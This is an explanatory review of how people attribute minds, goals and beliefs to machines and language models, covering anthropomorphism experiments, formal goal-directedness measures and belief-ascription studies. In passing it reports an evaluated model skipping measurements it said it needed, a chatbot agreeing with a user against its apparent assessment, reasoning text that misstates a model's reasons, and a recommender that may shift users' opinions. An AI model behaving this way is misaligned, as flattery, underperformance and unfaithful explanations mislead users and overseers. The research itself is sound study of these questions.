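Large language models are neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually to converse. They are far more fluent than ELIZA. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026; preprint 2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues tested whether what people hear about these models affects which mental capacities they attribute to them.

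In November 2024, the researchers recruited 489 American adults without specialist knowledge of AI and excluded 19 who had rushed or failed an attention check, leaving 470. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, based on one of Dennett's stances. The physical-stance video explained the mechanism by which language models produce text, the design-stance video presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the intentional-stance video presented them as possible companions. A fourth group saw no video. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

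People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. They gave higher ratings for what the researchers called cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones such as tiredness, which almost everyone rated near 1. The videos about machines and tools made no noticeable difference to these ratings.

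The difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities that the companion video had mentioned, so the viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard. Some viewers may still have guessed which answers the researchers were hoping for.

Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in August 2025 with 604 new participants and found the same effect on a shorter list of ten capacities. Reasoning, computing, knowing, remembering and having intelligence received an average rating of 5.22, while having free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness averaged only 2.19. On the whole, people were quite willing to say a language model knows things but mostly unwilling to say it has beliefs or intentions.

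Philosophers usually suppose that anyone who knows something also believes it. The participants may have been using "know" in the loose sense in which Searle's adding machine knows how to add. If so, many people who talk about what a chatbot knows would agree with Searle about its purposes, and the charge of anthropomorphism wouldn't apply to them.

The new participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of an imaginary language model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies so that half were wrong and half contradicted themselves. The companion video hardly changed how much people relied on Theta, though one might expect it to if it had changed what they really believed. Participants in all four groups gave the same answer as Theta about three-quarters of the time. The one exception was that people who had watched the video about machines followed Theta's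 self-contradictory replies less often than the others did.

This could mean that the companion video changed what people said more than what they believed. But the test is a poor way to tell, because people can rely on a source for facts without thinking it has intentions, as they do with calculators and railway timetables. In a better test, people would have to do something that makes sense only if the model has aims of its own, such as guarding against an attempt to deceive them.

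### One cause or several

Airenti's account offers the best case that a single cause leads people to see intentions in machines. When a driver talks to his car or a user talks to ELIZA, the machine takes the place of a human partner. But the car takes on that role because it fails, whereas ELIZA does so because it replies. The account also leaves out people who attribute intentions to something while describing it to someone else, such as the chess player who tells a friend that the program wants her queen, or the students who wrote about the triangles.

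The wish to predict might also connect the driver and the chess player, who both want to know what their machines will do next, but Heider and Simmel's students had no such need. A five-minute video about companionship also changed people's ratings of language models without making the models any less predictable. Faults have been linked to both lower and higher ratings. Among people who had watched the companion or tool video, those who had already worked with Theta's flawed replies gave language models lower cognitive ratings than those who hadn't. In the earlier study, troublesome computers got higher ratings for having a mind of their own, although the two studies asked about different qualities.

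The results therefore support several causes that can operate together. Failure and frustration seem to matter most for the car, while fluent language and how people present a program matter more for a chatbot. On present evidence, premise 2 is at best partly true, though none of these experiments tested it directly by comparing the two kinds of ascription in the same people.

### What a cause can show

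Even if premise 2 were entirely true, a shared cause would not make the ascription to the program false, though it could make people's impressions poor evidence for it. Similarly, if a mother would think her son musical whether or not he could sing, other people should give her opinion little weight.

The experiments can weaken the evidence for a program's mind in the same way. Asimo answered at random in every condition, yet visitors saw slightly more of a mind in the robot when it said yes and no equally often. If the balance of random answers can affect people's impressions, a strong feeling that a machine has a mind is poor evidence that it does. The reactions to ELIZA cast similar doubt on the feeling that a chatbot understands.

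Dennett recommended treating a system as a rational agent because it helps people predict what the system will do. If people see minds in machines partly because they want to predict them, they are doing it for the reason he gave. The findings about prediction therefore don't by themselves show that the practice is a bias.

Dennett judges the intentional stance by whether its predictions come true, which Waytz and colleagues did not measure. In their final study, 42 people watched videos of a dog, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. They treated two of these as humanlike and described the other two as a behaviourist would. They felt that they understood and could predict the humanlike pair better, but people can feel this way even when their predictions are wrong.

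Ascribing a mind to a machine can make people feel in control without helping them predict what it will do. The owner of the unpredictable Clocky knows that it will run away or jump on her, but deciding that it has a mind of its own gives her no idea which. Much like the driver with his car, she has taken the intentional stance where it can't help. The chess player who ascribes a wish to win to her program may have started from the same need to feel in control, but she finds out at the next move whether doing so helped her predict it.

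## Formal tests for goals in a system's behaviour

A chess player who correctly predicts that her program will protect its rook may be right by luck. Testing whether it helps to treat a system as an agent requires comparing how well that approach and a more mundane explanation predict its behaviour over many moves. Dennett and McCarthy gave informal criteria for deciding this, and since 2018 several groups of AI researchers have developed ways to calculate the answer.

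### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare two ways of describing a system. A device description is a fixed rule that gives an output for each input, such as "when there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description names a goal, and whoever uses it works out what the system would do to achieve that goal. People can describe any system either way, so the test is which description makes its actual behaviour more probable.

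They answer it with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(agent | behaviour) / P(device | behaviour) = [P(agent) / P(device)] × [P(behaviour | agent) / P(behaviour | device)]

The left-hand side is the posterior odds, the odds that the system is an agent after the observer has seen what it does. The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, the observer's odds before seeing this behaviour. Orseau and colleagues gave each description a prior probability of ½, so in their work this fraction is 1. The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, the probability that an agent would respond to its inputs in this way divided by the probability that a device would.

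To find P(behaviour | agent), the observer takes each goal she is willing to consider, works out the best actions for it, allows for some mistakes, and calculates how probable the behaviour would be. She then takes a weighted average of these probabilities. P(behaviour | device) is the same kind of average over fixed rules. In the most general version of the theory, a rule that takes ℓ bits to write down has a weight of 2^−ℓ, so a long rule counts for very little.

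### A robot and its charger

Suppose a robot on a grid makes ten moves, all north towards its charger. If it is seeking the charger, it makes each of these moves with probability 0.9. If it moves at random in one of four directions, the probability is 0.25. Each move is therefore 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 times as likely if the robot is seeking the charger, and the likelihood ratio for all ten is 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000. Even an observer who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against a goal would end with odds of about 366 to 1 in favour.

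This is less impressive than it looks, because random movement is such a weak alternative hypothesis. Consider the rule "always go north", and suppose the robot follows it nine times in ten. The rule predicts the ten moves exactly as well as the goal does, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand more moves in the same direction would not change it.

The observer has to move the charger, say to the east. A robot that seeks the charger should now go east with probability 0.9, and north with probability 0.033 if it errs equally often in each of the other three directions. A robot that follows the rule should go north with probability 0.9 and east with probability 0.033. A single move east therefore favours the goal over the rule by 27 to 1, and three favour it by nearly 20,000 to 1. Three moves north would favour the rule by the same ratio.

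A better rule, "move towards the charger's light", passes this test because it also sends the robot east. The observer could put a wall in the way to see whether the robot goes round it, but a defender of fixed rules could add a rule about walls. Each added rule makes the description longer, and ten extra bits divide its weight by 1,024, while the description "it is trying to reach the charger" stays the same length.

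Orseau and colleagues use this idea to explain why the thermostat is a borderline case. The rule "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room close to the set temperature" are about equally simple. Their opposite case is the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it only reacts to the current position. But describing it as a device would mean listing a great many numerical weights, while "it wants to win" is short. By this test, a system that contains only a fixed rule can count as an agent if the rule is complicated enough. Block's look-up machine, which he thought had no intelligence at all, would probably pass too.

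### Steering a triangle

Orseau and colleagues tried the calculation on a yellow triangle that moved around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. They considered only four goals, one for each balloon. A device could respond only to its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it, which still allowed about 10¹⁴ rules. The odds below follow from the likelihoods they published.

| Path of the triangle | Better description | Odds in its favour |
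|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The roundabout route to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect route to the magenta one, because the blue balloon was much harder to reach. The random path shows a weakness of any such comparison. Neither description fitted it well, and the device description came out ahead only because it fitted slightly less badly.

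On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When the researchers allowed an agent to change its goal along the way, the odds were roughly 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle was an agent. When they didn't, the odds were about a trillion to 1 in favour of the device description. Long paths produce enormous odds, but these can be misleading if the hypotheses are badly chosen.

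The result also depends on the list of goals. If the triangle had headed for an empty corner, none of the four goals would have fitted. If the robot's observer had given equal weight to nine other goals, all in other directions, her figure of 366,000 would have fallen to about 36,600. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the question "observer-relative", the term Searle used for features like being a paperweight. They mean that the answer depends on what the observer already knows and on how efficiently she can use each kind of description.

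### Late mornings and cold mornings

The angry driver could test his accusation against the car in this way. He suspects it fails when he is late, while his mechanic suspects it fails on cold mornings. Suppose each thinks the car fails eight times in ten under the condition he suspects and one time in ten otherwise.

Cold mornings when the driver is also late don't help decide between the two theories, because both predict that the car won't start. But these may be the mornings he remembers best, since scraping ice off the windscreen makes him late. Suppose the car started on four warm mornings when he was late and failed on three cold mornings when he had plenty of time. Each warm morning favours the mechanic's theory by 0.9 to 0.2, and each cold one favours it by 0.8 to 0.1. Together, the seven mornings favour it by 4.5⁴ × 8³, or about 210,000 to 1.

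### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe acts exactly as if it wanted to stop the water, but it would not adjust if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, "if their actions influenced the world in a different way."

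In their example, a mouse starts in the middle square of three. The cheese is in the right-hand square nine times out of ten and otherwise in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose three times out of four and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

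An experimenter changes one of these figures and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. If the cheese is now usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It should also choose left if the ice now usually carries it the wrong way. If both change, it should go back to choosing right.

A further experiment separates what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. The experimenter makes cheese equally likely in both squares, whatever the mouse does. If the mouse only cares about cheese, it should stop responding to changes in the ice, because where it ends up no longer affects its chance of getting cheese. A mouse that simply liked the right-hand square would still respond.

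Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, an algorithm that runs such experiments on every variable will correctly distinguish decisions from goals. One assumption is that agents always choose the best available action, which people often fail to do. The result also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If she includes only the mouse's position and leaves out the cheese, the algorithm will identify position as the mouse's goal.

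By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about most programs that learn by trial and error. The training process adapts to the effects of the program's actions, but the finished program usually doesn't, because nothing changes it after training.

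This test is harder to apply to a chess program. Suppose the rules change so that a player wins by losing all her pieces. If the programmers put the new aim into the program's scoring rule, its moves will change completely. Whether the program has adapted or the programmers have made a different one depends on what counts as informing it of the change. Kenton and colleagues require that an agent be aware of the change, but their definition doesn't explain what awareness is in a machine, and they put words such as "knew" in quotation marks.

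The definition is more useful for systems that might influence people. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommendation program for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build that model from records of past clicks. If users started reacting differently to what they saw, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommendations. The program could therefore still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

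### Goal-directedness as a matter of degree

Kenton and colleagues ask whether a system is an agent. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much it helps to predict a system's behaviour from a particular goal. They took the idea from Dennett and call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision, it is:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of log π_β(*d*) − log(1/*n*)

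Here *d* is the action the system takes and *n* is the number of actions open to it. π_β(*d*) is the probability that the system would take this action if it had the goal and pursued it with competence β, but otherwise behaved as randomly as possible. The second logarithm is the score for predicting that all actions are equally likely. MEG is therefore the average logarithm of a likelihood ratio like the one for the robot, with β chosen to fit the behaviour best.

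Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, where getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best-fitting β is log 2, which gives a predicted probability of 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's action under this prediction is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, using natural logarithms. A random prediction scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19. MEG is 0 for a mouse that chooses at random and 0.69 for one that always goes to the cheese, which is the maximum for one choice between two actions.

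A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from what the cheese is worth. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative score instead. A system scores 0 for any goal that its actions can't affect.

If nobody knows the goal, a researcher can search through many candidate goals and keep the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this on a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top and wind that sometimes blew the traveller towards it. They widened the target from one square to four, each time using the best possible policy for reaching it. The score for the true goal fell, because doing well at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. But the search still found goals with high scores, because the best policy always headed for the nearest target squares and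 so looked as if it were aiming only at those. The measure can therefore favour a narrower goal than the one the researchers built the policy to reach.

Searching for a system's goal is uninformative if any goal is allowed, because any system that always does the same thing in the same situation scores the maximum for the goal of doing exactly what it does. Dennett's lectern, similarly, always succeeds in staying where it is. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only goals about the system's surroundings, not its own actions. They warn that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

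### Language models stacking blocks

Researchers who want to test a language model therefore have to give it something to achieve beyond producing text. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to build towers in a simulated world of blocks. A weak model may fail at this however hard it tries, so they compared each result with what the model was capable of:

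GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and one task was to build the tallest tower from two of them. Suppose towers from randomly chosen blocks average 15 centimetres, and the model's towers would average 18 if it used its full abilities but actually average 17. Its goal-directedness is then (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67.

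Finding the 18 is the difficult part. The models couldn't see the blocks but could measure them any number of times, with a typical error of 10%. Everitt and colleagues first had each model estimate the height of one block as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of a builder that made the same errors and always picked the two blocks with the tallest estimates.

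The researchers ran each model 30 times on every task, with three, four and five blocks. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, and came close enough on the hardest tasks that the researchers couldn't be sure either model fell short. Every model measured the blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then built its towers without doing so. One of its readings was 11.32 centimetres, more than the height of any block.

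The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property rather than a quirk of one task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its full abilities. Everitt and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so these results aren't a good guide to current systems.

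A low score can also be interpreted in more than one way. The test measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short or finish quickly. A model that stops measuring early might be pursuing one of those trained goals very well. They also wonder whether some models become less "impatient" when the difficult step comes at the end. However, they measured how often the models checked the blocks, and those counts do not show that a model was impatient.

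*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why inferring goals and beliefs from behaviour is harder with language models than with animals. We can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, both the goals and the beliefs are uncertain. If a model building a tower measures a block only once, we can't determine from that tower alone whether the model aims to build a good tower and "believes" one measurement is enough, or represents the measurement as poor and aims to finish quickly.

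### Whether anything objective is being measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that researchers can't measure goal-directedness objectively. They imagine a mouse in a grid without cheese, where wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. But in both cases, if nothing the mouse does affects the outcome, MEG is 0 however it behaves. That seems right, since its behaviour then gives us no evidence about whether it wants cheese or black holes.

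Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Experimenters can tell these goals apart by swapping the cheese for bread, much as moving the charger distinguished the robot's goal from the rule about going north. But they can run only so many experiments, and there will always be two goals that would produce the same behaviour in all of them. This also applies to people, who are often unsure exactly what they want, so it doesn't show that machines have no goals.

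Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify each network's task from its weights. That program did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, though they concede that the failure may be due to the kind of program they used. The experiment used simple sorting tasks and examined raw weights, so it is weak evidence about what researchers might find in a language model's activity.

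Other researchers still expect to learn something from a system's internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both the moves and the internal representations of a language model finding its way to a target on grids that vary in size and number of obstacles. Examining the representations could reveal a difference between two systems that make the same moves, for example if only one has an internal state that tracks the target's location.

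Searle could accept all these results and reply that they measure only as-if purposes. Orseau and colleagues compare descriptions, and MacDermott and colleagues measure how well a goal predicts behaviour, so neither group claims to have found intrinsic purposes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that language models' increasingly sophisticated "intentional-like behaviour" is not evidence of intentionality as such. The tests distinguish the robot from the broken-down car, but we can't tell from a high score whether Searle is right about the robot.

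The yellow triangle is a good example for Searle. The calculation gave odds of about 940 to 1 that it was an agent heading for the magenta balloon, but it had no program for finding balloons, because the experimenters had chosen its path. If anyone wanted it to reach the balloon, it was the experimenters. The calculation had detected a real purpose but assigned it to the triangle, and nothing in the triangle's path could have corrected the mistake.

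## Beliefs and desires in language models

A language model is harder to interpret than a chess program, which has a known purpose and produces no statements about itself. Developers train language models on human writing, and predicting what people write often requires keeping track of what they think. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to represent Linda's ignorance and David's desire for the job, neither of which is its own. The model also produces phrases like "I think" and "I want", but these are common in its training text, so they are poor evidence that it thinks or wants anything. And because it can write as Linda in one conversation and as a helpful assistant in the next, it is unclear whose beliefs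 we would be ascribing.

Suppose the player sets up the earlier endgame from the program's side, so that the rook is hers. She asks a chatbot whether taking the knight would be a mistake, and it says yes, because a pawn would then take her rook. In a new conversation, she writes that taking the knight looks like a strong move, and it agrees. A theory of what language models believe should let us work out what the chatbot believes about the move.

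### Playing a character

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that the better these systems get at mimicking human language, the more vulnerable people become to anthropomorphism. He thought words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" made this worse. But the only alternatives he suggested were low-level descriptions of the mechanism, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted in a summary. In a companion paper, he and his colleagues proposed describing a chatbot as playing a role. We can then say the character believes the rook is in danger, just as we say Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer, without ascribing the belief to whatever produces the lines.

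In the simpler version of this account, the chatbot plays a single character. In the subtler version, many characters are possible, and the conversation so far makes some more likely than others. The player's first question suits a candid coach, who believes that taking the knight is a mistake. Her second suits an agreeable companion, who believes that it is a strong move. The model itself has no opinion about the move, so it does not contradict itself when the two characters disagree.

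This deals with the contradiction almost too easily, because if every change of answer counts as a change of character, the account fits any pair of answers. It is informative only if it also predicts something else, such as that the companion will praise her other weak moves. The comparison with acting is also incomplete, because a man who plays Hamlet has beliefs of his own, such as that he is on a stage. Shanahan's proposal lets people use mental terms for the character without settling whether the model has any beliefs of its own.

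Some philosophers ask whether the characters themselves have minds. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) say that illusionists think characters exist only as projections in the user's mind. Jonathan Birch defends this view by arguing that several language models may help produce one character's replies, so there is no single mind to identify with the character. Keeling and Street argue against him. Dennett's example of the stockbroker's order gives them some support, because it suggests that a pattern can survive a change in what produces it, but it doesn't show that the pattern in a character's replies is a mind.

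### Interpreting everything the model does

Interpretivists belong to the camp that Dung and Thormann (2026) call inflationists, who use mental states to explain what language models can do. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman gave a definition in 2025 that leads to a short argument:

1. A system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough.
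2. For some language models, an assumption of this kind does predict their actions well enough.
3. So those models have beliefs and desires.

The argument doesn't mention consciousness. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians* that on this view even very simple creatures can have attitudes such as belief. Critics see this as a fault. DeVita, for example, argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models* that interpretivism ascribes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

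Premise 2 is a claim about how models behave. For Goldstein and Levinstein, the crucial question about desires is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They thought the way models play games suggests that models can form plans, but they called the data "not decisive".

An interpretivist has to answer the question about the knight by finding the beliefs and desires that best predict everything the chatbot does, rather than by quoting either reply. Perhaps the chatbot believes that taking the knight is a mistake but wants to agree with the user. If so, it should avoid the move when asked to choose for itself, and praise other bad moves when the user suggests them. Or it may have no view of the move and follow the user's wording, in which case its own choices should be erratic too. If both interpretations predict its behaviour equally well, Dennett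 would say there may be no further fact about which is right.

She could also say that there are two believers, one in each conversation. A comment on the blog pauldfr argues that each conversation has roughly its own agent, and that people talk of role-play because they are misguidedly trying to find one set of beliefs for the whole model. Contradictory answers in different conversations are then no stranger than two people disagreeing. But this doesn't explain the contradiction if the player gets both answers in the same conversation.

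### Sixteen questions about the same case

If a model believes something, that belief should affect all its answers on the subject. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* by giving a range of models 500 cases in each of three fields. Some cases were patients from an American health survey who might have chronic kidney disease. Others were players in Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf. The rest were pairs of conditions from social science experiments, and the models had to predict which would produce the higher average result.

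The researchers asked each model sixteen questions about every case. In some, they asked how probable something was, and in one they asked for a decision, such as whether to vote a player out. In others, they told the model when to act, using three forms that should be equivalent for a rational agent. They might tell it to act if the probability was above one-third, tell it that missing a case was twice as bad as a false alarm, or tell it that it was betting at odds of 2 to 1.

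Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all sixteen answers. When the instructions imply a threshold *τ* for acting, their formula amounts to:

odds of acting = *c* × [odds(*z*) / odds(*τ*)]^β

Here odds(*x*) means *x*/(1 − *x*), *c* is the model's general readiness to act, and β measures how sharply the model responds to the threshold. Suppose *c* is 1, β is 3, and the model's degree of belief is 0.6, or odds of 1.5. With a threshold of one-third, or odds of 0.5, the formula gives odds of 3³, or 27 to 1, that the model acts. If the threshold is 0.8, the odds are about 19 to 1 that it doesn't.

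In their main test, they fitted a formula of this kind to each question using one set of cases. For new cases, they estimated *z* from the probabilities a model stated and used it to predict the model's decisions, then did the reverse. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked cases correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60 to 90% of the variation in answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two hidden numbers instead of one made no detectable difference.

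The formula's predictions for the most capable models remained accurate for a form of instruction and a field that the researchers hadn't used to fit it. These models also gave contradictory answers much less often when the wording changed. Some weaker models gave answers that seemed to depend on one hidden number but used different scales for different questions.

That suggests another explanation of the two replies about the knight. Suppose the chatbot's degree of belief that the move is a mistake is 0.6 in both conversations. If asked neutrally whether the move is a mistake, it might say "yes" whenever this number is above 0.5, but contradict a user only when it is above 0.8. It would then give both replies with the same degree of belief. This explanation also predicts what the chatbot will do with other moves, which a story invented after the event would not.

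Earlier, less favourable studies had found that models could make contradictory choices when a problem was framed differently, that their actions didn't always match their stated beliefs, and that their probabilities broke the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder replied that people do all these things too. For this reason, they looked for a belief that any single answer reflects only imperfectly.

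Worden (2026) makes a more general objection in *AI and World Models*, arguing that nobody can safely extrapolate from a neural network's past tests to its future behaviour. He compares such a network to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a vast table of unknown origin. The program could get 120 answers right and still get the next one wrong. Smolin and Wilder's success in new fields counts against the strongest version of this objection, because their short formula predicted answers it had not been fitted to. But Worden was concerned with safety, for which good predictions on average may not be enough.

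A simple risk calculator would also do very well on this test. If it turned a patient's age and blood pressure into a score and compared that score with whatever threshold it was given, that single score would explain all its answers. The experiment therefore supports ascribing beliefs to capable models only in the sense in which McCarthy ascribed them to a thermostat, though the models' beliefs would cover far more subjects. It also provides little evidence about desires, because the researchers told the models which outcomes to count as bad. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that it covered only questions with two possible answers.

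They also considered whether to ascribe a belief to the model as a whole or to a particular conversation. They let a model reason about a case for a while, then continued from that point in several separate copies and compared the copies' beliefs. The beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning, which gives some support to ascribing them to the conversation.

### Looking for beliefs inside the model

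Two chatbots might give the same replies about a chess move even if one knows the move is bad and the other has no view of it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes looking inside the system for propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that something is the case, or wanting or intending it to be. His long-term aim is "thought logging", which means keeping a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. For a system playing chess, the log might contain the goal of winning, then a judgement, with 80% confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move.

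Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough to determine what it believes or wants. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system may represent an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. It also matters greatly whether the system believes that a war has started or aims to start one.

Researchers already have methods for parts of this task. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues found activity in the middle layers of a language model that was important for its answer that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. When they altered the relevant layer, the model answered "Rome" instead and advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower. The altered model behaved as if it had a new belief, but only with some wordings. When given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower".

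An experiment with the board game Othello gave a more convincing result. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the game, then trained a second program, called a probe, to tell from the network's activity which squares held black or white tiles. A probe can pick up a correlation that the network doesn't use. So the researchers changed the activity representing a black tile on one square to represent a white one, and the network's moves became better suited to a white tile there. Chalmers says that most theories of mental content appeal to the information a state carries, how the system uses it, or both. The Othello experiment provides evidence that the network's activity carries information about the board and that the network uses it.

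These methods are still far from producing a thought log. A standard probe tests for one proposition at a time, and researchers can train it only if they know when that proposition is true. It is also unclear how to extend probes from beliefs to goals. Reading the reasoning that a model writes before answering is easier, but Chalmers notes that this text often misstates why the model gave its answer.

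Some AI systems store their apparent desires in plain English. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses language agents that store sentences in a memory stream, and suggests that an agent's best candidate for a desire is a stored sentence beginning "You desire that". Searle would presumably say that such a sentence, like the word "milk" on a shopping list, has meaning only because people give it one, while Dennett would ask how it affects what the agent does.

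Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal activity to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. The Othello experiment partly supports this view, because the probe's results became persuasive only when altering the model's internal activity changed its moves.

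A reliable probe for whether taking the knight loses a rook could help show what the chatbot believes. If the probe gave the same reading in both conversations, and the chatbot used the state it detected when choosing moves, there would be a good case that the chatbot believes the move is a mistake and agrees with the player anyway. If the reading changed with the wording, the chatbot would seem to have made two different judgements. Chalmers takes this second view of models whose verdicts depend on the prompt, and compares their case to what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but perhaps has different ones in different contexts.

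### Beliefs with the metaphysics left out

Chalmers thinks much of this research can go ahead without deciding whether machines have minds. He suggests generalised attitudes that don't require a mind, so that a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and have the goal of making it 70. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he uses the terms quasi-belief and quasi-desire for a similar purpose. A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be suitably interpreted as that of something with the belief. Interpretivists use this condition to define belief itself, but Chalmers uses it only to define quasi-belief. He ascribes quasi-beliefs to an entity tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the model in the abstract.

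If each answer fits the rest of its conversation, Chalmers can say that the player met two such entities with different quasi-beliefs. If the answers went back and forth within a single conversation, there might be no quasi-belief about the move. He accepts that models will lack some quasi-beliefs for this reason, but thinks their behaviour is consistent enough for them to have many others.

In the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) objects that even ELIZA, which endlessly asks questions, could be said to have a quasi-desire to know more about its user. He feels that language models differ from ELIZA in kind, and thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a quasi-belief is an actual belief. Attributing a quasi-desire to ELIZA helps predict very little beyond another question, so Chalmers can at least say that language models differ greatly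 from ELIZA in degree. But Congdon is right that the term "quasi-belief" only postpones the question of whether the belief is real. Quasi-belief is close to Searle's as-if intentionality, except that Searle denies that there is a real belief and Chalmers leaves this open. Someone who says only that a chatbot quasi-wants to help isn't making the mistake that Searle's charge describes.

### Why sceptics are not persuaded by consistency

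Sceptics would say that the chatbot has no belief about the knight in either conversation, and that matching answers wouldn't have shown that it had one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* argues that a more consistent chatbot might only produce a stronger ELIZA effect. It describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about what a system is like. That description omits Dennett's stronger claim that anything whose behaviour the stance predicts well enough is a believer. Sceptics who reject that claim need to say what else a believer must have. The paper mentions having goals and motivations of its own and taking part in shared activities.

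*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* defends the more radical view that words have meaning only if the speaker has the right intentions, and that language models can't have them. If so, the chatbot's two replies don't contradict each other, because neither means anything. The paper accepts that people can still learn from such text, so the player could learn from the first reply that her rook is in danger. But an interpretivist would reject the premise that models lack intentions, so the argument can persuade only people who are already sceptical about models.

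A recent experiment on Moore's paradox gives sceptics better evidence. The paradox is that a sentence such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, but nobody can sensibly assert it, because a speaker who says that it is raining presents herself as believing it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models whether sentences like this made sense when a speaker called Robin said them, using 200 different statements. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than flat contradictions, as people do.

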